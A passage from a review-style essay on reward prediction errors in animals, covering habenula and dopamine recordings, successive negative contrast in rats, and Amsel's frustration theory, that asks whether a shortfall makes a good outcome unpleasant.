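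Recordings from particular cell types complicate that conclusion. Suzuki, Seagoe and colleagues (2026), in *Tachykinin 1 neurons in the lateral habenula signal negative reward prediction error*, recorded from habenula neurons that express the gene Tac1. Mice learned to poke their noses into a port for sugar water, and the experimenters then sometimes gave them less than usual or none. The neurons became more active when the mice got less than they expected, and the increase grew with the shortfall. Changing either the expected or the actual amount changed the response. An air puff had only a weak effect.

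Emily Sylwestrak, the senior researcher, calls the cells a "disappointment meter", which seems a fair description of what they measure. They respond differently when a monkey gets six drops after expecting ten than when it gets six after expecting six. Whether they measure disappointment in the sense of a negative reaction is a separate question. Their weak response to air puffs counts against the idea that they carry a general signal for bad events, but it leaves open whether their own signal feels bad. Nausea and a burnt finger are both unpleasant, and nobody would expect them to excite all the same cells.

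Corniquel, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional profiling of heterogeneous lateral habenula subpopulations reveals distinct responses*, found another habenula cell type that is sensitive to expectations. Their mice chose between two ports, one of which gave water 90% of the time and the other 10%. After 50 rewards the ports swapped without warning. Neurons carrying the gene Prokr2 became sharply more active when water failed to come, and more so if the same port had given water on the previous trial. A mouse that has just been rewarded presumably expects more, so the gap between what it expects and what it gets is larger. When the mouse had just switched ports, the previous outcome made no difference, which the team suggests may mean that expectations reset when an animal tries a different option.

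The Prokr2 neurons send dense connections to the midbrain areas that control dopamine, so they are a plausible source of the dips in dopamine. But their activity also rose, more slowly and less strongly, while the mice were drinking their reward. If activity in these cells were unpleasant in itself, drinking would have to be slightly unpleasant too. But the recordings average over many cells, and different ones may have been active in the two cases.

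Nobody has yet reported what happens when experimenters switch the Tac1 neurons on or off during a shortfall, but Sylwestrak's team plans to try it. They will have to aim the light carefully because the neighbouring medial habenula also contains Tac1 neurons. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* describes these as responding in the opposite direction and as part of a possible reward pathway. Light that strays by a fraction of a millimetre could reach them, and the experiment might then test pleasure instead of disappointment.

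### A shortfall with reward still to come

Most of these experiments compare a reward with no reward. Testing the claim that shortfalls stay aversive when every outcome is good requires comparing a large reward with a smaller or later one. Lee and Hikosaka (2026), in *Lateral habenula and periaqueductal gray neurons signal reward prediction error*, came close to this comparison with monkeys.

They recorded from the habenula and from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in pain and defensive behaviour such as escape. A background picture first showed the monkey whether to expect a lot of juice or a little. In one task the monkey was then certain to get juice, but sometimes a "bad" object appeared first, and the monkey had to avoid looking at it and wait for a good one. The bad object only added time and effort. Habenula neurons responded very differently to good and bad objects.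 Neurons in the periaqueductal gray stayed below their baseline firing rate whichever object appeared.

In the other task, the monkey could miss out on juice. After a picture that signaled a lot of juice, an object indicated that the chance of getting it was 100%, 50% or zero. The periaqueductal gray became active only when the chance was zero. The habenula had already responded when a shape on the screen signaled this less rewarding task, although the monkey could still get juice.

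The pattern resembles the illustrative formula from the first section, in which valence is the reward plus a weighted prediction error. The habenula seems to track how the outcome compares with what was expected, and the periaqueductal gray seems to track whether anything good is left. If the periaqueductal gray had more to do with distress than the habenula does, bad news would be informative without being distressing as long as the overall prospect was still good.

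That condition may well not hold, for two reasons. Lee and Hikosaka interpret the activity of the periaqueductal gray as helping the monkeys control their movements and stay engaged in the task, so it may be weak evidence about feelings. Losing all chance of reward was also the larger drop. Before the shape appeared, the monkeys didn't know which task was coming, so they expected a chance between 50% and 100%. The announcement lowered this to 50%, a fall of less than 50 points, while the worst object lowered it from 50% to zero. A region that responds only to large enough shortfalls would produce the same result, and Green and colleagues' account of frustration would suggest this kind of response.

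### Signals that rise when reward fails

Dopamine does not fall everywhere in the brain when an expected reward is missing. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) measured dopamine in four regions at once in seven mice. When water failed to follow a tone, dopamine fell in the dorsal striatum and the accumbens, but rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning, and the basolateral amygdala, which contributes to emotional learning. An air puff raised dopamine in all four regions. The team explains the results by treating each dopamine response as a mixture of prediction error and the physical intensity of the event, in proportions that differ between regions.

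An event can be unpleasant without a fall in dopamine, which is a problem for using the dopamine dip as a marker of unpleasantness. The mice clearly disliked the air puffs, as they licked much less in anticipation on the next trial. Yet dopamine in the accumbens rose after an air puff and fell after a missing reward. The habenula lesion experiment found that air puffs inhibited dopamine neurons, but it measured the firing of individual cells in the midbrain, while Bouchard and colleagues measured the dopamine that reaches other regions.

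In *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023), Seiya Ishino, Masaaki Ogawa and colleagues in Kyoto trained rats on a task in which a rat that got no reward could move on to the next chance of one. Unlike the classic dopamine neurons, some became more active when an expected reward failed to come and less active when an unexpected one arrived. The rise in dopamine in the accumbens accompanied the rats' efforts to get the next reward. One dopamine signal for a missing reward thus drives the animal to keep trying, while the dip in the classic neurons weakens its attachment to whatever failed.

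Another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, also rises. In *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility* (Sarpong, Pass and colleagues, 2025), 11 mice ran through a virtual maze with two arms, only one of which gave a reward. Once the mice were choosing correctly about 82% of the time, the experimenters switched the rewarded arm. The unexpected failures that followed triggered widespread increases in acetylcholine in the dorsal striatum. These increases predicted "lose-shift" behaviour, meaning that the mouse tried the other arm next. Inhibiting the cells that release acetylcholine there made the mice shift less. Before the switch, an unrewarded choice had produced a small fall in acetylcholine, so the absence of a reward wasn't enough to cause the rise.

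Acetylcholine may also help animals unlearn a cue that no longer predicts reward. Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction*, measured acetylcholine through 55 to 99 tiny optical fibres in each mouse. In the front upper part of the striatum, acetylcholine fell after positive prediction errors and rose after negative ones. When the researchers blocked its release there, the mice still learned that a cue predicted water, but they were worse at unlearning this once the water stopped.

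Ceasing to respond and trying the other arm are both sensible reactions to a failure, and a very simple program could do either. The inhibition experiments show that the acetylcholine signal contributes to the reaction, which most recordings can't show. But the experiments don't show whether a mouse that switches arms is annoyed. People often switch from one option to another without annoyance, for instance when they try a second key in a lock.

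### Avoiding the place where dopamine stops

*The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review, explains that until the 2010s the evidence that dopamine acts as a prediction error was almost entirely correlational. Experimenters could not control dopamine neurons quickly or selectively enough to imitate an error. Optogenetics gave them that control, and also let them test indirectly whether an animal minds the imitated error.

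The usual method uses a box with two chambers. In a real-time place aversion test, light silences the mouse's dopamine neurons whenever it is in one of the chambers. If the mouse spends less time there than mice whose neurons don't respond to light, it is avoiding the silencing. In a conditioned place aversion test, the experimenter first pairs one chamber with silencing over several sessions, then lets the mouse choose between the chambers with the light off. Avoidance in this test shows that the mouse remembers the chamber as a worse place, and it can't be a direct effect of the light on how the mouse moves.

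Mice prefer a dark room to a lit one. In *Aversive behavior induced by optogenetic inactivation of ventral tegmental area dopamine neurons* (2014), Teruko Danjo and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons while mice were in the dark room. The mice promptly began to avoid it, and they later avoided the place they associated with the silencing. The effect disappeared when the researchers reduced D2 dopamine receptors in the accumbens.

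If mice choose a room they normally avoid over a dark one where their dopamine neurons are silenced, the silencing is probably worse than neutral, not just a little less pleasant than ordinary life. Such a choice is better evidence than mice avoiding one of two equally dull chambers, which could be a mere preference.

Schultz notes that rodents also do more of whatever reduces the inhibition of their dopamine neurons, whether the experimenter inhibits these neurons directly or through the cells that connect to them. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Punishment* reviews experiments in which stimulating the pathway from the habenula acted as a punishment. In *Activation of lateral habenula inputs to the ventral midbrain promotes behavioral avoidance* (2012), Alice Stamatakis and Garret Stuber showed that mice would work to switch such stimulation off. But stimulating the whole pathway activates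 cells that respond to pain and attack along with those that respond to shortfalls in reward. In *Aversion Encoding and Behavioral State Modulation of Physiologically Defined Cell Types* (2025), Zouridis, Schmors and colleagues distinguished four firing patterns among habenula neurons, and found that the cells that responded most to foot shocks were the ones that fire rarely and in bursts. The mice might therefore be escaping something that resembles pain more than disappointment.

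All the place tests share a deeper difficulty. If a dopamine dip is a negative prediction error, it lowers the animal's estimate of what it was doing or where it was, which is enough to make it go elsewhere. Suppose a program starts with an estimate of 0 for both chambers and a learning rate of 0.1, and someone replaces its prediction error with −1 for every second it spends on the left. After five seconds, its estimate for the left chamber is −0.5, and from then on it chooses the right. It does so even with the interference switched off, which is conditioned place aversion. It would also work a lever that stopped the interference, if it had one.

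We should therefore see place aversion whether silencing dopamine neurons feels bad or only acts as a teaching signal. The mouse experiments do rule out a third possibility, that dopamine activity only correlates with learning and has no influence on what the animal does. To separate the first two, it would help to look for reactions that a lower estimate of the place's value doesn't explain, such as a rise in stress hormones, or avoidance that weakens when the mouse gets an anti-anxiety drug.

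### Is a natural dip long enough to hurt?

In a typical real-time test, the neurons stay silent for as long as the mouse remains in the chamber. If it stays for 20 seconds, the silence lasts a hundred times as long as a 200-millisecond dip. This seems closer to a long, unbroken run of letdowns, or to a shutdown of the whole reward system, than to a single letdown. Mice could find that awful and still hardly notice a natural dip, much as people mind holding their breath for a minute but not the pause between two breaths.

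Briefly silencing dopamine neurons can teach rats to respond less to a cue. In *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors* (2016), Chun Yun Chang and colleagues adapted a procedure called over-expectation. Normally, a rat learns that a tone and a light each predict food, then gets both cues together and expects more food than it would from either alone. If it gets only the usual amount, it has a negative prediction error and later responds less to each cue. Chang and colleagues removed this shortfall and instead briefly paused the rats' dopamine neurons when the food arrived. The rats later responded less to the cue, as if they had received less food than they expected.

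In the ordinary version of the task, the error is negative even though the outcome is good, because the rat gets as much food as each cue had always brought. The experiment with light shows that a pause can have the same effect on learning as that error, but it doesn't show that the rats disliked the pause. A weaker response to a cue can mean that the rat finds the cue unpleasant, or that it has less reason to head for the food cup.

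Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, tested more directly whether silencing dopamine neurons is unpleasant. They used cues that came after a reward instead of before it. Rats normally learn that such a cue goes with that particular reward and that the reward is now over. Silencing dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue abolished both kinds of learning. Control experiments showed that the cue had not become aversive, as it should have if the brief silencing were a small punishment, and that the rats had not simply stopped noticing the cue.

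Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal that helps to link events, whatever their value. If so, a pause need not be good or bad for the animal. A more modest explanation of their result is that dopamine neurons may normally become more active as the cue begins, and the light may only have cancelled that increase. The rats would then have missed a burst without having a dip.

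A more direct test would use the two-chamber box with pauses of natural length. The light could silence the neurons for a fifth of a second every half minute in only one chamber, giving a mouse about as many dips as it might have in a day of ordinary letdowns. If mice still avoided that chamber, the length of the silence would be an unlikely explanation, though the avoidance could still come from learning alone.

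To test the claim about good outcomes, the experimenter would also have to add a reward. Chang's rats were getting food when their dopamine neurons paused, but they never got to choose between food with a pause and no food. They would probably choose the food, which would mean the pause was a drawback that the food outweighed. If they turned it down, a shortfall would have made a good outcome worse than getting nothing.

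## Experiments that cut an animal's reward: successive negative contrast

Experimenters can also produce a shortfall without manipulating the brain, by training an animal on a good reward and then giving it a poorer one. If the animal still likes the poorer reward, its reaction is direct evidence about whether good outcomes can disappoint.

The monkeys that refused lettuce when they expected banana were in an early experiment of this kind, run by Otto Tinklepaugh in 1928. That same year, in the same laboratory, M. H. Elliott switched rats from wet cereal to sunflower seeds. Rats will usually eat sunflower seeds, but Green and colleagues report that these rats rejected them.

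A rat that leaves its seeds may just like cereal more, so a comparison group helps in interpreting the rejection. In 1942 the psychologist Leo Crespi published experiments in which rats ran along an alley to reach food. Rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one. Researchers call this effect successive negative contrast, and they call the animals that always get the smaller reward unshifted controls.

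The controls matter because plain learning wouldn't make a rat less eager than they are. Suppose a rat expects a reward of 32, the reward drops to 4, and the learning rate is 0.5. The rat's expectation falls to 18, then 11, then 7.5, and approaches 4 without going below it. If its eagerness followed its expectation, the rat would stay keener than a control for a while and end up equally keen. Contrast is a fall below the control's level, so something besides the updated estimate must be holding the rat back.

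### The sucrose test

Most of the evidence comes from rats drinking sugar water. Flaherty, Grigson and Rowan (1986) used the standard procedure in *Chlordiazepoxide and the determinants of negative contrast*. They gave hungry rats a 32% sucrose solution for five minutes a day for ten days, and then a 4% solution. Controls got 4% from the start. Some laboratories cut the sugar to 2% instead.

Rats normally drink 4% sucrose readily. Just before the cut in one of these experiments, the controls licked about 1,240 times per session for 4% sucrose, while the other rats licked about 1,390 times for 32%. After the cut, the rats switched from 32% to 4% licked far less than the controls. The gap is usually largest in the first reduced session and gone by the fourth or fifth.

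Rats vary a lot in how strongly they react to a cut in reward. In *Relationship of negative contrast to animal models of fear and anxiety*, Flaherty, Greenwood and colleagues (1998) cut the sugar for 59 rats. Every rat licked less, with drops ranging from 44% to 89% and averaging 68%, but none stopped drinking. Flaherty's group had earlier described such a rat as in conflict, drawn to the 4% solution because it is rewarding and repelled because it is worse than the 32% solution.

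We can't use the illustrative formula from the first section to determine whether the first taste after the cut feels good or bad overall. If value equalled sugar concentration, that taste would have a valence of 4 − 28 × weight, which is negative for any weight above one seventh. But concentration is a poor measure of value, since rats hardly lick more for a solution eight times as strong. Continued drinking wouldn't show that the taste felt good either, because a hungry rat might keep drinking even while it felt bad.

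The recovery does fit the learning rule. As the rat's expectation falls towards 4%, the shortfall shrinks, and after a few days little of it remains. Contrast also weakens when more time passes between the last strong solution and the first weak one, presumably because the memory of the better reward fades.

### Signs that the cut is unpleasant

Pecoraro, de Jong and Dallman (2009), in *An unexpected reduction in sucrose concentration activates the HPA axis*, measured stress hormones in rats after cutting the sugar in their water from 32% to 4%. Corticosterone rose on each of the first two days after the cut, as did ACTH, the hormone that triggers its release. Hormone levels did not differ between rats that had always had 4% and rats that had always had 32%. Weak sugar water apparently stresses rats when they expect something better, but not in itself.

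A cut in reward also makes rats less sensitive to pain, a common effect of stress. Green and colleagues cite tests with a hot plate and with fine filaments that press on the skin. The rats' reaction to the sugar itself varies between experiments. In the first experiment of *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats*, the rats whose reward was cut drank less than the controls for only one session.

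Other stressors add to the effect. Restraining rats beforehand suppressed their drinking if the experimenters also cut the sugar, but had no effect on rats that got their usual solution. Injecting an irritant into a hind foot also strengthens the reaction to a reduced reward.

Rats may also seek relief. In one experiment that Green and colleagues describe, rats drank more alcohol after sessions in which their sugar had fallen from 32% to 4%. Afterward, the rats that had drunk more poked their heads into more holes in a board, a sign of reduced anxiety. Access to a running wheel prevented the increase in drinking. This looks like self-medication, but rats that recover faster from a cut work harder for alcohol, which is unexpected if rats want alcohol to relieve distress. Green and colleagues suggest that frustration may instead make animals seek new sensations.

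Each sign, taken alone, can be explained without distress. Excitement can raise corticosterone, for example. But excitement doesn't explain well why a hungry rat would leave sugar in the tube, and the combination of signs is hard to explain unless the rat is in some sort of distress. The bigger limitation is that the control rats always get sugar. Without a group that gets none, these experiments don't show whether a downshifted rat would have been better off with no sugar that day.

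### When anti-anxiety drugs help

Chlordiazepoxide, a benzodiazepine tranquilliser, substantially reduces contrast when rats first get it before the second session with the reduced reward, but has no effect on contrast if they get it before the first. Alcohol has the same pattern of effects.

In their 1986 experiments, Flaherty and colleagues tried to find out what changes between the two sessions. The memory of the strong solution is a day older by the second session, which might make the comparison easier to disrupt. To test this, they made half of their 48 rats wait two days instead of one between the last strong solution and the first weak one. The drug still did not reduce contrast in the first session with the weak solution.

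They then gave other rats all their weak solution in one 20-minute session, four times the usual length. Chlordiazepoxide did not reliably change contrast in the first five minutes but eliminated it in the next five. When they repeated the experiment and counted licks minute by minute, the drug began to work in about the seventh minute. Rats seem to need some experience of the weak solution before the drug can reduce contrast, but a few minutes are enough.

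The gap closed partly because the controls slowed down, probably as they filled up, while the drugged downshifted rats kept licking at about the same rate. "Eliminated" therefore overstates the recovery, although undrugged downshifted rats stayed well below their controls over the same minutes.

Chlordiazepoxide also increases rats' appetite, which could hide some of their reluctance to drink. But in the experiment with the two-day wait, the drug increased licking by a similar amount in every group and left the contrast intact, so appetite alone doesn't seem to explain the drug's effect.

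The early failure isn't a matter of dose either. *Chlordiazepoxide and the Moderation of the Initial Response to Reward Reduction* (1990) reports that none of four doses, from 3 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, reliably helped in the first reduced session, though the two lower doses helped in the second. Familiarizing rats with the 4% solution before they first tasted the 32% one didn't make the drug work earlier.

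Some other anti-anxiety drugs don't reduce contrast. In *Effect of serotonergic drugs on negative contrast in consummatory behavior*, Flaherty, Grigson and colleagues (1990) found that buspirone, which acts on the brain's serotonin system, had no effect on contrast at any of six doses or with 24 days of continuous treatment. Midazolam, another benzodiazepine, eliminated it. Barbiturates and morphine also reduce contrast to some degree, but haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, does not. The state these drugs relieve in a downshifted rat may overlap with anxiety without being identical to it.

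### Noticing a shortfall without minding it

Flaherty explained the timing by proposing that the rat reacts in stages. It first detects that the solution has changed, then judges the new one worse and searches for the old one, and only later becomes upset. In informal observations, the first long pause in licking seemed to come after about 20 seconds, but Flaherty and colleagues estimated in 1986 that the cut took about five minutes to become aversive.

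If they were right, a rat can register a shortfall in reward and change its behaviour for several minutes without minding. This would be the best evidence so far that registering a shortfall and minding it are separable in an animal with a brain much like ours.

Two other findings support the theory. An earlier experiment by Flaherty's group found a large rise in corticosterone on the second reduced day and none on the first. In the 1998 study, Flaherty and colleagues compared each rat's reaction to the cut with its behaviour in standard tests of fear. The drop in licking on the first reduced day was unrelated to behaviour in those tests. On the second and third days, a larger drop was associated with more reluctance to leave the home cage for an open space and more freezing in a box where the rat had received shocks. However, only half the rats took the shock test, about two months later.

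The hormone result has not held up well. Pecoraro and colleagues tried to extend it and found a stress response on both days. In one of their experiments, the response was stronger on the first day.

Bentosela, Ruetti and colleagues (2006), in *Administration of Corticosterone After the First Downshift Trial*, tested the theory by giving rats corticosterone, a stress hormone that strengthens the memory of an electric shock when given just after it. If the first taste of weak sugar is also an unpleasant emotional event, corticosterone given just afterwards should strengthen that memory too and prolong the contrast. If the rats are merely searching for the stronger sugar solution, the hormone should have little effect.

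Downshifted rats that got corticosterone right after the first reduced session spent less time at the drinking tube the next day, and took longer to recover, than downshifted rats that got a dummy injection. The hormone had no detectable effect on rats that had always had 4%, or on downshifted rats that got it three hours after the session.

The corticosterone injection probably strengthened something that made the rats less willing to drink, and not just their memory that the tube now gave 4% sucrose. If it had strengthened only that memory, the rats should have expected less the next day and recovered sooner, but they recovered later. So even if corticosterone strengthens memories of any surprise, pleasant or not, that alone probably wouldn't explain the result.

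Experiments with opioids suggest the same conclusion. Morphine weakens contrast in the first session with the reduced reward, and drugs that block opioid receptors strengthen it. This evidence is harder to interpret because opioids also affect how much animals enjoy sweet tastes.

Bentosela and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats reacted less to the later cut if sessions of plain water had been mixed in at random with their 32% sessions. Rats given chlordiazepoxide before the water sessions did not have this protection in the first session after the cut. The water sessions seem to have made rats more resilient only when they went through them undrugged.

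The drug's early failure may also have a simpler explanation. Amsel's theory distinguishes an immediate reaction to a missing reward from a learned anticipation of it. Chlordiazepoxide may reduce only the anticipation, which takes a few minutes of experience to develop, just as a tranquilliser can calm someone waiting for an injection without taking away the pain of the needle. The timing would then separate two kinds of distress, and the first five minutes would still be unpleasant.

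Interfering with the amygdala also disrupts contrast. Green and colleagues cite experiments that temporarily inactivated its central part, others that destroyed its basolateral part, and one that infused the tranquilliser diazepam into the amygdala. These rats may have noticed the cut and not minded, or they may have forgotten how good the 32% solution was. Either would make them drink like controls. To rule out forgetting, experimenters would need to show that the same rats still respond to the lost sugar in some other way.

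### Other explanations for the drop in drinking

Perhaps the rats drink less simply because the weak solution tastes unfamiliar. They have learned to drink a very sweet one, and the habit doesn't fully carry over. Flaherty and colleagues thought something like this might contribute to the first moments of contrast.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why animals respond badly to a reward cut, because an improved reward is also unfamiliar and it increased liking in mice. Clarkson, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, found that mice switched from 4% to 32% sucrose licked in longer bursts than mice that had always had 32%. A burst is a run of licks without a pause of half a second or more, and longer bursts are a standard sign that an animal likes the taste.

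The cut may instead make the weak solution taste worse without causing any separate bad feeling, much as lukewarm water feels cold after a hot bath. The day between sessions makes a purely sensory after-effect unlikely. So does an experiment in *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, in which rats had 32% sucrose in one box and 4% in another. When they later got 4% in the 32% box, they licked in shorter bursts for the first two minutes than they did in the other box, so the effect depended on what they had learned to expect in each place.

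The same experiment supports a milder version of the taste explanation, because the rats drank similar amounts in both boxes overall. Expecting 32% may have made them enjoy the 4% solution less without making them unwilling to drink it. Sastre, Lin and Reilly report a related result in *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast*. In four experiments, downshifted rats drank much less than controls, but they showed no contrast in how they pressed a lever, licked an empty spout or ran along an alley to reach the drink.

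Reduced enjoyment doesn't obviously explain the stress hormones, or why restraint adds to the contrast effect. If contrast were only reduced enjoyment, a good outcome might never become bad, only less good than it could have been.

### Choosing and pressing after a cut

Experiments with food pellets avoid some of the problems with taste, since every pellet tastes the same. In one test, rats learn that one lever comes before 12 pellets and another before 2, and they come to prefer the 12-pellet lever. The experimenters then cut its reward to 2 pellets as well and let the rats choose. According to Green and colleagues, the rats switch to the lever that always came before 2.

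A plain prediction-error learner wouldn't switch levers. With a learning rate of 0.5, its expectation for the downshifted lever would fall from 12 to 7, 4.5 and 3.25, but never below 2. It would keep preferring that lever until it became indifferent. The rats' switch suggests that they value the downshifted lever at less than its new reward, as they would if they remembered the disappointment.

The switch away from the downshifted lever may be fragile. In *Frustration, Overtraining, and Habit Formation*, Sheehan and Papini report that rats with ten training sessions came to prefer neither lever, a result that a plain learner could also produce. Rats with 30 sessions switched to the lever that had always given 2 pellets, but went back to the downshifted one after a single trial. Sheehan and Papini suspect that the long training had created a habit.

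The choice test also seems to depend on different brain processes from the sucrose test. Disrupting the dorsal hippocampus, which is important for memory, prevents the switch between levers but doesn't affect contrast in drinking. Even a reliable switch would show only that rats prefer 2 pellets that aren't disappointing to 2 that are, not that the disappointing pellets were worse than none.

In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) measured how long rats held down a bar. Rats pressed 12 times for each reward of either 4 pellets or 1 pellet. When the team cut the larger reward to 1 pellet, the eight downshifted rats held the bar down for longer on each press, and the seven controls did not. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the number of presses per reward hadn't changed. Altering the signal lights while keeping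 the reward the same had no effect on press length, which is also evidence against the idea that any change would lengthen presses.

The evidence for a difference between the groups was modest (P = 0.04), and it came from a second attempt. The team first tried the cut with 20 presses per reward, but the rats in both groups earned fewer than five rewards per session on average. It is also unclear what a long press means. A rat may press for longer because it is irritated, or just to make sure the press registers.

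### Animals in a worse mood

If contrast reflects disappointment, an animal's mood might affect it. For nine days, Clarkson and colleagues picked up some mice by the tail, which mice dislike, and moved others in a plastic tunnel. The tail-handled mice were then more anxious in a raised maze, and later turned out to have larger adrenal glands, a sign of long-term stress. All the mice then got a sucrose solution for ten days, and for the next eight days some got a weaker or stronger one.

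After a cut from 32% to 4%, both groups of mice licked in shorter bursts than controls for the first four days. Only the tail-handled mice still did so over the next four. Both groups reacted equally positively to an increase from 4% to 32%. Tail handling seems to have prolonged the mice's disappointment without reducing their pleasure in an improvement.

The difference in duration between the two groups was only just statistically significant (P = 0.043). The follow-up comparisons had about 62 degrees of freedom, which would fit 64 separate measurements, but each involved only 16 mice. The team therefore seems to have counted each mouse several times, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

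If mood changes how long a shortfall hurts, the weight on the prediction error in the illustrative formula varies within a species. The same 4% solution could leave a contented mouse above the neutral point and an anxious one below it.

Studies of early stress and housing give this idea some support. *Long-term changes in cognitive bias and coping response* reports that rats stressed in adolescence reacted more strongly than unstressed rats to a cut in reward as adults, although the two groups' lick rates after the cut didn't differ reliably. Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition*, cite experiments in which rats and pigs from barren housing were slower to approach a reduced reward than animals from enriched housing.

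Their own experiment with 24 calves didn't show this. They cut a milk reward from 0.5 to 0.1 litres, and the calves took equally long to reach the bottle whether or not they'd been given daily access to a larger, more interesting pen. The calves did slow down over the trials within each day. But no group had always received 0.1 litres, so we can't tell whether the calves were disappointed or just less eager for such a small drink.

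## Amsel's frustration theory and the runway experiments

Rats drink less when their sugar water gets weaker, but a missing reward can make them run faster, or keep running long after the food has stopped. Abram Amsel tried to explain these reactions with a single unpleasant state, frustration. His theory bears on whether disappointment is unavoidable because it predicts when that state should appear and fade.

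Amsel began with the question of why animals stop making a response that no longer brings food. Clark Hull, an influential learning theorist, had attributed this to two kinds of inhibition, roughly a fatigue that builds up with each response and a learned tendency to hold back. In *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"*, Amsel (1991) recalls thinking that Hull's account was incomplete because animals also learn to anticipate frustration.

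### From expectation to persistence

Suppose a hungry rat repeatedly finds food at the end of an alley. Eventually, the sight of the alley makes it expect food. If the food is then missing, the rat has an immediate unpleasant reaction, which Amsel called primary frustration. A rat that had never found food there would not react this way.

The rat then associates the reaction with whatever was around at the time, much as a dog that gets a shock in a room may come to fear the room. On the next run, the rat expects food but also anticipates being frustrated, which Amsel called anticipatory frustration. This makes the rat hesitate, in conflict about whether to approach.

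If the food never returns, the rat eventually stops running. But if food comes on some runs, the rat sometimes runs while anticipating frustration and finds food anyway. The anticipation then becomes a sign that food may be coming, and starts to encourage the rat to run. This is counterconditioning, in which an unpleasant signal comes to produce the response to a pleasant one. Green and colleagues compare it to an experiment by Ivan Pavlov, in which dogs repeatedly got food after a shock to the leg. In time the shock made them salivate instead of pulling the leg away.

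The simple learning rule has nothing that corresponds to anticipatory frustration, because a negative prediction error only lowers the expectation. In Amsel's theory, the error also leaves a memory of having been frustrated, which could explain why rats drink less after a cut in reward than rats that always got the smaller reward.

### The double runway

To show that primary frustration exists, Amsel and an undergraduate, Jacqueline Roussel, built two runways end to end. The first runway's goal box was also the start of the second, which had its own goal box. Hungry rats found food in both boxes until they had learned to expect it. Then, on a random half of the trials, the experimenters left the first box empty.

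In 1952, Amsel and Roussel reported that rats ran down a second runway faster after finding the first box empty than after finding food there. This result became known as the frustration effect. Amsel and Roussel argued that frustration adds to the rat's hunger and makes it run harder.

The effect grows with the size of the shortfall. Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, trained ten rats to expect eight pellets in the first box and sometimes gave them six, four, one or none. An empty box raised their average speed in the second runway by 26%, and smaller cuts raised it by less. All ten rats ran fastest after no pellets and progressively slower after one, four, six and eight. Sixteen rats that had learned to expect four pellets showed much the same pattern.

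A third runway showed that the effects accumulate. The rats ran down it fastest when both previous boxes had held less than usual.

Six pellets are a good outcome for a hungry rat, so this seems to be evidence that even a good outcome is frustrating when it falls slightly short of what the rat expected. However, the rats that got six pellets had eaten less than the ones that got eight. And when Bower gave them 12 or 16 pellets, they ran more slowly than usual.

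### Does eating slow the rats down?

In 1957, J. P. Seward and colleagues suggested that the empty box might have no effect. Eating might briefly dull a rat's hunger, so that rats run at their normal speed after an empty box and more slowly after a meal.

Allan Wagner, who later helped devise the learning rule, tested this in 1959 by adding rats that had never found food in the first box, so they were neither eating there nor had reason to be frustrated. They ran down the second runway about as fast as the other rats did after food, and more slowly than those rats did after an unexpectedly empty box. So the unexpectedly empty box seemed to speed the rats up. But Stout, Boughner and Papini (2003), in *Reexamining the frustration effect in rats*, point out that later experiments with this control did not always replicate his result, and that most researchers cited Wagner and stopped using a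 control.

The frustration effect also changes during training, which it should not do if it came only from eating. Amsel and J. S. Ward used signals to show rats whether the first box would contain food. The effect was absent at first, appeared as the rats came to expect food, and disappeared as they learned which signal meant an empty box. Bower also found that the effect was no weaker later in the day, when the rats had eaten more.

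Papini and Ramallo (1990), in *Primary Frustration in the Red Opossum (Lutreolina crassicaudata)*, saw a similar pattern in four opossums that ran to a piece of meat and then back to the start. When the meat was missing, they ran back faster in the 10th and 20th sessions but not in the 2nd or 30th. Papini and Ramallo suggest that the opossums hadn't yet learned to expect meat by session 2. This explanation is a little doubtful because the same animals had trained on the task 15 weeks earlier, though they were slow at the start of the new training and may have forgotten much of it.

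Stout and colleagues separated the two explanations by varying the time between the outcome and the next chance to respond. Rats pressed a lever that unpredictably gave them a pellet half the time. After a gap, the lever came back, and this time pressing it always led to a pellet eventually. The table shows the average presses per minute for eight rats over the first five seconds after the lever returned.

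| Previous outcome | After a 2-second gap | After a 20-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| No pellet | 39.1 | 31.1 |
| Pellet | 20.0 | 31.0 |

After 20 seconds it made no difference whether the rats had got a pellet, so 31 presses a minute is a reasonable estimate of their normal rate. They pressed about 8 times a minute more than that two seconds after missing a pellet, and about 11 times a minute less two seconds after getting one. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

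The evidence for this is less consistent than the table suggests. The slowing after a pellet was not statistically reliable in this experiment or in a second one with the same rats. It was reliable in a third experiment with new rats, but there the speeding up after a missed pellet no longer faded reliably as the gap got longer. The case for two effects therefore depends on combining the three experiments.

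In the third experiment, some of the rats had only about two seconds between trials. The rats' rate after a missed pellet was the same whatever the gap, so the change came entirely from the effect of eating. Stout and colleagues suggest that a rat is less frustrated by a missing pellet when its memory of the last one is still fresh. If they are right, a shortfall may matter less to an animal whose rewards come in quick succession.

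Even if missing a reward does make rats run faster, this doesn't show that it feels bad. Bower proposed that the rat's excitement about the food in the first box might persist when the box is empty and carry over into the second runway. Similarly, a child who opens an empty present may tear into the next one out of eagerness. Stout and colleagues cite an experiment in which damage to the amygdala, which is involved in fear, eliminated the frustration effect. This fits Amsel's theory somewhat better than Bower's, but the amygdala also responds to rewards.

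### Why occasional rewards make animals persist

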